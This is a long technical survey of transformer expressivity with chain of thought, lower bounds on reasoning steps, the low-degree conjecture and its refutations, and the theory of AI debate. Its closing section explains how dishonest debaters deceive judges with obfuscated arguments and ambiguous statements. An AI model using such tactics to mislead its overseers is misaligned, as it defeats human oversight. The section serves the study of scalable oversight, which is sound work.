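Most language models write one token at a time, adding each new token to the text and then running again on the result. The tokens a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. The 2022 theorem doesn't cover models that run this way, because Merrill and Sabharwal's formal setup doesn't allow a transformer to use its own earlier output.

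A model can compute parity by writing the running parity after each bit. Given the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last bit is the answer. At each step the model combines one new bit with the previous result, which takes very little depth. The longest path through the whole computation has a length of about the number of steps times the number of layers.

The same approach works for any circuit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T steps are enough to simulate a circuit with T gates, even at constant precision. The model can write the gates' outputs in order, using earlier outputs to compute later ones. At constant precision this is a provable gain, since parity is impossible without the steps and becomes easy with them. At logarithmic precision the gain depends on the unproved assumption that some problems with polynomial-size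 circuits lie outside TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of steps to running time. They show that t reasoning steps can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves a head along a tape, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and how the head moved. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up all the moves to find the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate t reasoning steps in time of order t² + n², up to logarithmic factors. Together with the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey, this gives the following picture at logarithmic precision:

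| Reasoning steps | What fixed-depth transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Order n | Everything a finite-state machine can, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |

The constructions use idealised attention and slightly modified layers. They also show only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

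A constant-depth circuit can simulate a chain of log n tokens (second row), even though depth log n was enough for parity and for combining rearrangements, because such a chain contains very little information. With a fixed vocabulary, there are only polynomially many chains of that length, so the circuit can check them all in parallel to find the one the model would have produced. Running the same layers log n times over every position is more powerful because each pass carries forward information about the whole input. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that such looped transformers can do strictly more than chain of thought with the same logarithmic number of iterations.

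Extra tokens help only if their content depends on earlier computation, because filler widens the circuit without adding depth. He and colleagues trained small transformers that combined lists of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly by writing out each running result. When they replaced these results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as guessing.

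### Lower bounds without assumptions

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first unconditional lower bound for transformers with any constant number of layers. It covers decoders, the design most language models use, in which each position has access only to earlier text. The task is a series of L lookups, where the result of each lookup helps determine where to look in the next table. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order of use and puts the query at the end, so the positions that hold the tables have no access to the information that determines which entries matter.

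Attention heads are separate copies of the attention operation within a layer. Let H be the number of heads in a layer, d the number of values each head handles, and p the number of bits per value. Chen and colleagues prove that a network with L layers can't perform L lookups if H·d·p is at most n^(2^(−4L)). A network with L + 1 layers can perform them with H·d·p growing only like a power of log n, and so can a single-layer network that writes L reasoning steps.

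The proof treats sections of the prompt as players who exchange short messages, with one round for each layer. Players early in the prompt can't remember messages from later players. The proof uses this limit to find a large set of tables that lead to the same messages, even though some of them require different answers. It wouldn't work for encoders, where every position can attend to the whole text. Encoders need only about log L layers for this task, and a similarly strong bound for them would imply a breakthrough on general threshold circuits. The result therefore depends on restricting each position to earlier text, as well as on the number of layers.

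The bound is also far too weak to predict when a real model will fail, although it proves that one more layer can make an exponential difference in the size a model needs. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so if H·d·p is 100,000, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of more than about 10¹²⁸⁰ tokens.

### How many reasoning steps a problem needs

If reasoning steps remove the limit, it matters how many a problem requires. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study an idealised model in which each attention head attends to exactly one position. They prove that parity needs a number of steps proportional to n, so writing out the running parities is optimal up to a constant factor. Multiplication, finding a median, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph also need at least linearly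 many steps.

The proof uses a relative of the switching lemma. Fixing a small share of the input can draw the attention heads away from most of the other bits, so that every value inside the network depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits. We can then determine each token of the chain by fixing a constant number of further bits. If the chain is much shorter than n, we can determine all of it, and so the answer, while leaving most of the input free. That is impossible if the network computes parity, because parity depends on every bit.

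Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a different idealised model, in which only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of individually chosen tokens can cross from the first part of the input to the second, wherever we split it. In this model, deciding whether an input has more ones than zeros requires linearly many steps, because the fixed-size summary can't hold a count. Parity requires no steps, because one bit can carry the parity of the first part.

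Parity is therefore hard in one model and easy in the other. A transformer with ordinary attention and logarithmic precision can in principle compute both parity and majority in one pass. To evaluate a claim that some problem "needs linearly many reasoning tokens", a reader has to check which of these models the proof uses and whether real networks resemble it.

The hard-attention model gives the better prediction for parity. Amiri and colleagues report that practical transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long inputs without a chain, even though suitable weights exist. One explanation is that changing any bit changes the parity, which requires weights so finely tuned that training rarely finds them. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, on inputs of up to 500 bits, the chain could skip some running parities, but the network succeeded only if the chain included at least about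 every third one. Tomlinson and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used a roughly linear number of tokens on their three test problems, and that its accuracy fell sharply when they limited it to too few tokens.

### What it costs to supply more depth

A reader can judge a bound of this kind by identifying the resource that the theorem holds fixed and asking how hard it would be to supply more. For parity circuits, the resource is the number of layers, and a few more are easy to add. On a million bits, going from 3 layers to 21 reduces the construction from about 10³¹¹ gates to about four million.

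Transformers can get more depth by making more passes, but each pass has to wait for the one before. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if the number of reasoning tokens grows linearly with input length, computation grows at least quadratically, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones. On an input of 1,000 tokens, an algorithm that takes n³ steps could need a billion reasoning tokens. In theory, transformers can solve every problem in P with polynomially many steps, but many of the algorithms would be too slow to run this way. Transformers still can't solve NP-complete problems with chains of polynomial length unless P = NP.

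Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that fixed depth also helps make transformers practical, because it lets computers process all the positions in a training text in parallel. They conjecture that any equally parallel design will have similar limits. Some current products also answer in one pass to save time, including Jev, which was introduced in September 2026 for tasks such as classification and routing.

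Graders of reasoning often work in one pass too. A process reward model that scores the steps of another model's chain of thought in a single pass is still subject to the limit, even though writing out those steps lets the other model avoid it. He et al. note that such a grader can check a list of running results, since each follows easily from the one before. If it sees only the final answer, it can't check that answer reliably unless one pass is enough to solve the problem. In the rearrangement problem, running a reliable one-pass checker on all 60 possible answers in parallel would solve the problem at fixed depth.

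## Judging whether the problem itself is hard

The bounds on fixed-depth transformers are weak evidence that combining rearrangements is hard, because a model that writes out its steps does it easily. For other problems, theorists have proved that several classes of method fail, and nobody knows of an efficient method outside those classes either. How strongly do such failures suggest that no efficient method exists?

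### How far a bound should change the odds

In this section, a problem is easy if some polynomial-time method solves it and hard if none does. A lower bound is evidence that a problem is hard to the extent that the bound is more likely to hold for a hard problem than for an easy one. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds that the problem is hard by this ratio gives the updated odds.

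If a problem is hard, no class contains an efficient method for it, so the bound must hold. If the problem is easy, the bound holds only if the class contains none of the efficient methods. Let q be the share of comparable easy problems on which the class fails. Assuming that theorists are equally likely to prove a true bound in both cases, a proof favors the problem being hard by a likelihood ratio of 1/q.

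Suppose 100 problems are hard and 100 are easy, and two classes of method, A and B, each fail on 10 of the easy ones.

| Bounds proved | Hard problems that fit | Easy problems that fit | Chance that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Against A | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Against A and B, if their failures are independent | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Against A and B, if they share nine of their ten failures | 100 | 9 | 92% |

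The bounds against A and B each have a likelihood ratio of 10, but their combined ratio is 100 only if the failures are independent. If A and B usually fail for the same reason, the bound against B adds almost no evidence. If A contains B, the bound against B adds none, because the bound against A already covers every method in B.

The value of q varies widely between classes. If A failed on 80 of the easy problems, the bound would raise the chance that the problem is hard only from 50 to 56 per cent. Monotone circuits fail on matching, which is easy, so a monotone bound alone is weak evidence. For slice functions q is zero, because negation saves at most a polynomial factor. In most cases theorists can estimate q only from how a class has performed on problems known to be easy, and a newly defined class has no such results yet.

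### Planted problems

This kind of inference is most developed in the study of planted problems, in which someone hides a structure in random data. In planted clique, each pair of n vertices has an edge with probability ½. Someone then picks k vertices at random and adds every missing edge between them. The task is to find these vertices, or just to tell such a graph from a purely random one.

Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, summarizes what is known about finding a clique of k vertices planted in a random graph of n vertices. A random graph already contains cliques of about 2 log₂ n vertices, so a smaller planted clique is impossible to identify. Exhaustive search can find a larger one in time n^O(log n), but the known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be at least a constant times √n. With a million vertices, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. Nobody knows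 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for sizes in between.

NP-completeness concerns the worst inputs, so it doesn't show that a problem is hard on the random inputs considered here. Reductions between random problems are hard to construct because they have to turn one distribution of inputs into another. Most of the evidence therefore comes from lower bounds against three classes of methods.

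A **low-degree polynomial** test computes a polynomial in the input bits, usually of degree about log n. For a graph, the number of edges has degree 1 and the number of triangles has degree 3. The advantage of a polynomial is the difference between its averages on planted and random data, divided by its standard deviation on random data.

The number of edges in a random graph with a million vertices has a standard deviation of about 354,000. Planting a clique of 3,000 vertices adds about 2.25 million edges on average, or 6.4 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. A clique of 100 vertices adds about 2,500, or 0.007 standard deviations. This advantage grows like k²/n for a clique of k vertices in a graph of n, so counting edges starts to work when k is around √n. For much smaller k, no polynomial of degree about log n does substantially better than counting edges.

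**Sum-of-squares** algorithms search for a proof that no structure of the required kind exists. At degree d, the proof may use only polynomials of degree at most d and the fact that squares are never negative. Finding such a proof is a convex optimisation problem that takes time n^O(d). Many sum-of-squares lower bounds are for certifying that random data contains no hidden structure. Certifying this is at least as hard as detecting planted structure, so these bounds are weaker evidence that detection is hard.

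**Statistical queries.** These algorithms apply to planted problems that provide many independent samples.

Sum-of-squares also fails on planted clique when k is well below √n. But this bound and the low-degree bound have a common origin. Wein explains that calculating the low-degree advantage was a main step in the sum-of-squares proof, and that the low-degree method grew out of this work. Under suitable conditions, theorists can also convert low-degree bounds into statistical-query bounds and back.

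The three classes can all fail on an easy problem. One example uses random equations modulo 2, each with three of n variables, and the task is to tell whether the right-hand sides are random or come from a hidden solution. With 10,000 variables and 20,000 equations, Gaussian elimination does this quickly. Low-degree polynomials need around n^1.5 equations, or a million, and Wein notes that sum-of-squares, statistical queries and a prediction method from statistical physics also fail. Someone who multiplied the likelihood ratios for all these failures would have been almost certain, wrongly, that the problem was hard.

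### The low-degree conjecture

In his 2018 doctoral thesis, Samuel Hopkins proposed conditions under which low-degree polynomials should do as well as any efficient algorithm. For graphs, his low-degree conjecture requires that:

- in the random case, every possible edge is an independent fair coin toss;
- relabelling the vertices doesn't change the probabilities in the planted case;
- the advantage stays bounded for all polynomials up to some degree slightly above log n, such as (log n)^1.1.

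Noise is then added to the planted graph: with some fixed probability ε, each edge is replaced by a new coin toss. The conjecture is that for any ε above zero, no polynomial-time test can tell the noisy graph from a random one with an error rate that shrinks to zero. The noise is meant to defeat Gaussian elimination and similar methods. A proof of the conjecture would imply that P ≠ NP, so its supporters have relied on other reasons to believe it.

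One reason is that low-degree polynomials can imitate many of the best algorithms. Spectral methods, for example, build a matrix from the data and look at its largest eigenvalue. Suppose that with random data all n eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and that a hidden signal adds one of 1.1. If n is a million, the sum of the eigenvalues' 146th powers is at most a million for random data, while the signal's eigenvalue alone contributes more than a million. This sum is a polynomial in the entries of the matrix, and the power needed to detect the signal grows like log n, which is why the conjecture uses degrees just above log n.

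The other main reason is the track record of low-degree predictions. Wein lists dozens of problems, including community detection, sparse regression and several ways of finding hidden patterns in matrices, for which these predictions agree with the best known algorithms. But where no efficient algorithm is known, agreement shows only that nobody has beaten the prediction yet. The cases that help estimate q are those where an efficient algorithm exists and low-degree polynomials also succeed. Wein makes much the same point and reports many such cases. The list leaves out problems where other efficient algorithms are known to beat low-degree polynomials, so it isn't enough on its own to estimate q.

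Researchers rely on the conjecture well beyond the problems that inspired it, including in arguments that certain cryptographic systems are secure. As recently as July 2026, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* based hardness claims on a version of it.

The advantage compares only averages. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* that a polynomial could have the same average in both cases and still be distributed differently. So even an advantage of zero doesn't formally rule out every test based on low-degree polynomials.

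### Counterexamples from codes and lattices

*Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020) refuted Hopkins's version of the conjecture for real-valued data. It used Reed–Solomon codes, which protect a message by storing the values of a polynomial at many points. If the polynomial is a random straight line, any two values look like independent random numbers, but together they determine all the others. The same is true of any t + 1 values of a random polynomial of degree t. A low-degree test that combines only a few values at a time therefore can't tell the code from random numbers, but a decoder that uses all the values can, even if some are wrong.

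In Holmgren and Wein's construction, each real number stores both a value and its position, so the data can still be decoded after shuffling. Hopkins's noise replaced a small share of the numbers and left the rest exact, so the decoder could correct the errors. Holmgren and Wein proposed repairing the conjecture by adding a little noise to every number. They also used a binary code to show that the conjecture fails without its symmetry condition. They think these results help define where the low-degree method applies, rather than undermine it.

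Zadik, Song and colleagues (2022) later studied a more natural problem in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, where samples in d dimensions belong to two clusters. Each sample is Gaussian noise except along one hidden direction, where its component is exactly 1 or −1 depending on its cluster. Low-degree bounds suggested that an efficient algorithm needs about d² samples (a million for d = 1,000), and sum-of-squares bounds suggested at least about d^1.5 (about 32,000). Zadik and colleagues solved the problem with d + 1 samples (1,001).

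Their method relies on the fact that any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation. In two dimensions, suppose the samples are (0.2, 1.1), (1.4, 0.2) and (−2.2, 0.4). Then

1 × (0.2, 1.1) − 2.5 × (1.4, 0.2) − 1.5 × (−2.2, 0.4) = (0, 0).

The same relation must hold for the components along the hidden direction, so if the unknown cluster labels are x₁, x₂ and x₃, then x₁ − 2.5x₂ − 1.5x₃ = 0. The only solutions with labels of 1 and −1 are (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), so the first two samples belong to one cluster and the third to the other. Solving linear equations with these labels then gives the hidden direction, which is (0.6, 0.8) in this example.

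With 1,001 samples there are far too many combinations of labels to try them all, so Zadik and colleagues use the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, or LLL. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and LLL finds a fairly short vector in a lattice in polynomial time. They construct a lattice in which wrong labels give extremely long vectors, so the short vector that LLL returns reveals the right labels.

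The method needs very precise coefficients and exact labels. Label noise of size 1/d, or even 1/d¹⁰, would break it. The problem contains plenty of random noise, but none along the hidden direction, so the result doesn't contradict Hopkins's conjecture. Zadik and colleagues still regard low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds as meaningful, provided readers check what kind of noise a problem has.

That check matters for planted clique because replacing even a small share of edges would destroy the clique. Even if true, Hopkins's conjecture would have covered only a noisy version of the problem, in which the hidden vertices have unusually many edges between them but not every possible edge. Zadik and colleagues conclude that the low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds don't give a principled reason to think planted clique itself is hard, though they know of no way to solve it with LLL.

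LLL also beats the statistical-query bound for this problem. Ding and Hua derived that bound from the low-degree calculation, so it was never independent evidence that the problem was hard.

### The refutations of 2025 and 2026

No one refuted Hopkins's conjecture for binary data until 2025. By then many researchers were using a more general form, in which a bounded advantage up to degree D means that any successful test takes roughly n^D time or more. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) constructs graphs with zero advantage up to a degree nearly proportional to n when the noise is low. Yet a test can recognise these graphs in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n).

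Their graphs also encode the values of a hidden polynomial. Each value takes up about log n edges, so even light noise damages most of them. List decoding still returns a short list of candidate polynomials that includes the right one. The test has to guess which vertices hold the encoded values, and this search accounts for the n^O(log n) running time.

Buhai and colleagues also found a case in which the largest eigenvalue of a matrix reveals the signal but low-degree polynomials don't, even with noise. This weakens the argument above that polynomials can imitate spectral methods, which requires the signal's eigenvalue to exceed the rest by a fixed proportion. The random matrices in their example have dependent entries, so the case falls outside Hopkins's conditions, but so do many problems researchers apply the method to. Buhai and colleagues conclude that a vanishing advantage may still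 count as evidence of hardness, though a theory built on it needs more care.

That left the polynomial-time version, which Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted in July 2026. Mao's graphs meet all of Hopkins's conditions:

1. Each vertex gets a hidden point and a string of bits. The bits are the values, modulo 2, of a fixed set of polynomials of degree r at that point, with r at least 3.
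2. A random rule, the same for every pair, decides whether two vertices have an edge. The rule is linear in each vertex's string.
3. A random relabelling hides which vertex has which point.

Mao chooses the points so that the strings of any small group of vertices are linearly independent. Any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges then behaves exactly like independent coin tosses, so the advantage is zero up to that degree.

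To recognise such a graph, the test picks a constant multiple of log n vertices as anchors, along with √n other vertices. For each of these other vertices, it makes a column of bits showing which anchors the vertex is connected to, followed by products of those bits. In a random graph, these columns are almost always linearly independent. In the planted graph, every entry is a polynomial of limited degree in the vertex's hidden point. The number of columns exceeds the dimension of the space of such polynomials, so some columns must be sums of others. Gaussian elimination detects this in time proportional to n², about as long as it takes to read the graph.

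Ordinary elimination on the graph's own edges would fail with noise. Mao's test works because the noise leaves many columns intact. With 50 anchors and one edge in a hundred replaced, about 60 per cent of the columns keep all their original edges. These columns are still linearly dependent, and including the damaged ones doesn't change that.

The test works only when the noise is below a fixed rate, but this refutes the conjecture, which covers every rate above zero. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that an efficient test can still detect after noise. Stated that simply, the condition would assume much of what the conjecture is meant to predict, and finding a more natural condition is an open problem. Mao used several ChatGPT models while developing the proofs. He had received a reply from GPT 5.4 that an earlier approach couldn't combine symmetry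 with efficient decoding, and discussions with GPT 5.6 led to the final construction. Mao checked all the proofs independently.

These refutations show that q is above zero even under Hopkins's conditions, but not how far above, because they use graphs designed to defeat the conjecture. Few problems from statistics are likely to contain a hidden code. Problems built from equations modulo 2 are a greater worry, since they have algebraic structure from the start. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives noisy equations of this kind for which a polynomial-time algorithm exists, although low-degree predictions suggest exponential time. The example lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required.

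The amount of noise also matters. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that no well-established conjecture covers problems whose noise rate shrinks as the number of variables, n, grows. At a rate of n^−0.7, a problem with a million variables would have errors in about one equation in 16,000.

### When a bound covers every efficient method

A lower bound against a class settles whether the problem itself is hard if methods in the class can simulate every efficient method with modest overhead. Then q is zero, as it is for slice functions. Hsieh and colleagues prove an even stronger result for n-bit strings when reordering the bits doesn't change a string's probability in the planted case. If the low-degree advantage is close to zero up to a degree of order log n, the noisy planted strings are statistically almost identical to random ones, so no algorithm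 can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs.

For example, suppose the planted strings are random strings of 1,000 bits with an even number of 1s. Any 999 of the bits are independent coin tosses, so polynomials of degree up to 999 have no advantage. Without noise, checking the parity helps distinguish planted strings from random ones, since half of all random strings have an odd number of 1s. If noise replaces even one bit with a new coin toss, the parity becomes random. If it replaces each bit with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that it replaces none of them is about one in 23,000.

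The proof depends on the symmetry. When every order of the bits is equally likely, a test needs only the number of 1s. If low-degree polynomials can't distinguish the two distributions, then after noise is added, the number of 1s can differ very little between them. Relabelling the vertices of a graph is a much weaker symmetry because it can't move edges independently. Mao's construction uses the structure that relabelling preserves. Hsieh and colleagues expected their strongest guarantee to fail for matrices.

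A bound against a class can also extend to all efficient methods if some named assumption implies that the class is optimal. Wein cites a proof that low-degree tests for planted clique are optimal, in a precise sense, if planted clique is hard for k well below √n. The proof can't support that assumption, but anyone who accepts it can use low-degree calculations to work out what efficient tests for planted clique can achieve.

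Reductions show that other problems are hard under the same assumption. For instance, some versions of sparse PCA, which looks for a high-variance direction involving only a few variables, are hard if planted clique is. Wein calls hardness based on planted clique perhaps the "gold standard" for random problems, because a reader has to judge only one assumption. But a fast algorithm for planted clique would remove the support for all of these results, so they are not independent evidence of hardness.

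Assumptions from cryptography can provide more independent evidence that a problem is hard. Zadik and colleagues note that LLL solves the exact version of another problem, in which the hidden components are evenly spaced. With noise whose size is any fixed power of 1/d, that problem is hard if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. This conclusion covers every efficient algorithm and doesn't depend on low-degree polynomials being a good guide.

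## AI debate with the human judge treated as a black box

Clique and parity have exact definitions, so a program can check an answer. Much of the work people want from AI systems has no such definition. People have to judge whether a contract protects a client or a research plan is sound, and they can't do this directly if the work is long or technical enough. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on such work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one method, debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.

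### How the game works

Two systems, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide how long a passport takes. Neither debater mentions beaches or the weather, because each picks the reply most likely to win. If both play well, this single line of argument is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves were good.

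Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Theorists prove theorems about debate by modelling the people and AI systems as algorithms. They treat human judgement as an oracle that answers short yes-or-no questions. The judge is a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the debaters' statements and can query this oracle. In later versions the debaters can query it too, because a trained model can often predict what a person would say. A protocol specifies who says what and when, and how the judge picks the winner. Theorists measure the number of questions that people have to answer, the judge's running time, and the amount of computation an honest debater needs to win. The 2018 model omits the last of these. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in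 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes and Bob argues that it is no. At the end, the judge applies a polynomial-time procedure H to the question and the statements. With perfect play, the length of the debate determines what it can settle:

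| Statements | Alice wins if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P |
| One | There is an x for which H(q, x) is true | NP |
| Two | There is an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Polynomially many | The same pattern continues, with "there is" and "for every" alternating | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger. The last row follows from a standard theorem that every problem in PSPACE can be written as an alternating formula of this kind. Alice makes the choices for the "there is" statements and Bob makes them for the "for every" statements, so perfect play gives the right answer.

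Counting the primes below 2ⁿ is one such problem. There are six primes below 16. If Alice claims there are seven, the debate might go like this:

1. Alice claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again disputes the second figure.
3. Alice claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second.
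4. Alice claims that 15 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, the debate has about 200 rounds. The judge adds up Alice's figures in each round and tests a single number at the end. But Bob has to know which half contains the error, and the best prime-counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or 10³⁰ here. The theorem assumes that he can do this computation.

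Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. But the theorem gives them hope that weak supervision need not limit what people can safely get from a strong system.

### Why a single prover is not enough

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose answers a randomised polynomial-time checker can verify by questioning one all-powerful, untrusted prover. A single prover is therefore enough for checking answers to PSPACE problems, which would seem to make the second debater unnecessary.

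The method recodes logic as arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose a prover claims that "x or y" is true for all four settings of x and y, when it is true for only three. All calculations are modulo 101.

1. The checker asks for the polynomial s(x) that results from adding up x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1. The right answer is x + 1, but then s(0) + s(1) = 3, which would expose the lie. The prover has to send something else, such as the constant 2, for which s(0) + s(1) = 4.
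2. The checker picks a random x between 0 and 100, say 37. Two different linear polynomials agree at no more than one point, so the prover is almost certainly committed to a new false claim. Here the claim is that s(37) is 2, when it is really 38.
3. The checker asks for x + y − xy as a polynomial in y with x = 37, and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. It then picks a random y, say 58, and compares the prover's polynomial with its own calculation of x + y − xy.

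The lie survives with probability at most 2/101. Quantified formulas need extra steps to keep the polynomials simple, but the idea is the same.

In the last step, the checker must evaluate the formula at x = 37 and y = 58, which it can do because it has the formula. Now suppose that the formula is replaced by a person's opinion on whether a contract is fair, where x and y record whether two optional clauses are present. The person can answer for each of the four combinations, but can't answer for x = 37 and y = 58, because a clause is either present or absent. If an oracle did return answers at such points, they would almost certainly be inconsistent with one another.

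*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE becomes false when the parties have access to a black box, so it doesn't relativise. If the oracle is random, then with probability 1 there are problems in PSPACE relative to that oracle that a single prover can't prove to the checker. The debate theorem does relativise, because the debaters make ordinary statements, H asks the oracle ordinary questions about them, and the alternating formula doesn't change. Two competing debaters therefore reach PSPACE relative to any oracle.

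Some theorists have concluded from this that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. They call this rule the relativisation heuristic, and it is only a heuristic because nobody has defined precisely which results fail to relativise. It also applies only when the judge is something like a person. If a program can do the checking, single-prover methods may work again. Techniques that don't relativise are often more powerful, so a way around the heuristic would be welcome. Relativising is also not enough to make a result relevant. An oracle that every party can query represents the limits of human judgement, but it does not limit what the debaters can compute, which turned out to be the more serious gap in the 2018 model.

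### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions came from physics and included problems about an iceberg and a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and settle on a meaning later. The researchers countered it with cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when the statement was made. This copy has no access to the later debate.

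The researchers found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. To construct one, a debater defending a wrong answer picks a relevant sub-claim that has about a 50 per cent chance of being true, then argues that it is true and that it implies the answer. Since the answer is wrong, either the sub-claim is false or it doesn't imply the answer, and the opponent can't tell which. The debater then defends each part in the same way. Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 pieces, and as few as one of them may be wrong. An opponent who guesses at every split would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding that piece.

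Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false. The judge sees a long argument in which every step examined looks right, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. The judge sees the same thing when the argument is honest and the opponent is lying. Honest arguments in the experiments were also long. Two that Barnes and Christiano show had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side on a final sub-claim.

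They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a factoring challenge, to illustrate the problem. The question is whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

1. The honest debater says it does, because a standard primality test shows that the number is composite. The debater supports the test with a proof in two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right about composites.
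2. The dishonest debater says it has none and also gives two parts: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none above X.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false but not which.
4. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that one of its parts must be wrong without knowing which.
5. Both sides keep splitting their claims. Every piece of the honest proof is correct. So is nearly every piece of the dishonest one, except for those that contain a factor.

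The smaller factor is below 2¹⁰²⁴. If the dishonest debater halves the range each time, an opponent who guesses at every split has about a one in 10³⁰⁸ chance of reaching the factor.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that proving a primality test correct is much easier than factoring, so failing to find mistakes is better evidence for the honest proof than for the dishonest one. They were more worried by the physics arguments, where they could find no such difference.

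People could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question in the project. This observation shows that the problem arises in real debates between people, but not how often trained AI systems would exploit it. The claim that a judge can't tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones is inferred from failed attempts to find a distinguishing feature, and someone might still find one.

The RSA example contains a proof that if factoring is hard, no efficient debater can always pick the false half. A debater who did would find a factor in about a thousand rounds. This conditional hardness result applies to one set of rules and one family of questions.

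Barnes and Christiano also make the much broader claim that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA. A problem is in MA if every correct yes answer has a polynomial-length proof that a randomised polynomial-time checker accepts with probability above 2/3, and the checker accepts any supposed proof of an incorrect yes answer with probability below 1/3. They reason that a debater with limited computing power can be relied on to catch a flaw only by reading the whole argument or by sampling it at random. Sampling works only when a few errors can't make the conclusion false, because then any argument for a false conclusion must contain many errors. In both cases, a randomised checker with a written proof could do everything the debater does.

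They offer this as an analogy, without proof. To turn it into a class-relative lower bound, someone would have to define the class of protocols it covers and show that every protocol in the class fails on some problem outside MA.

### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, introduced in a 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, avoids obfuscation by dropping the recursion. Alice has to write out every step of her reasoning. Bob reads it all and points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and the few earlier steps it depends on.

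For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs time of order T log T, and the judge needs only a constant number of human answers. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because each step is a short claim that Bob can check. The factoring trick fails because Alice would have to write a line for each of about 2¹⁰²⁴ possible factors.

That version assumes people always give the same answer to the same question. The paper also covers uncertain human judgement, with the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her estimate, and otherwise Bob wins.

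If Alice's estimate is off by 1/T at each of T steps in such a debate, the errors can add up to a badly wrong final answer without any step looking suspicious. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every human probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, for some K. The number of human answers the debate needs then grows like K².

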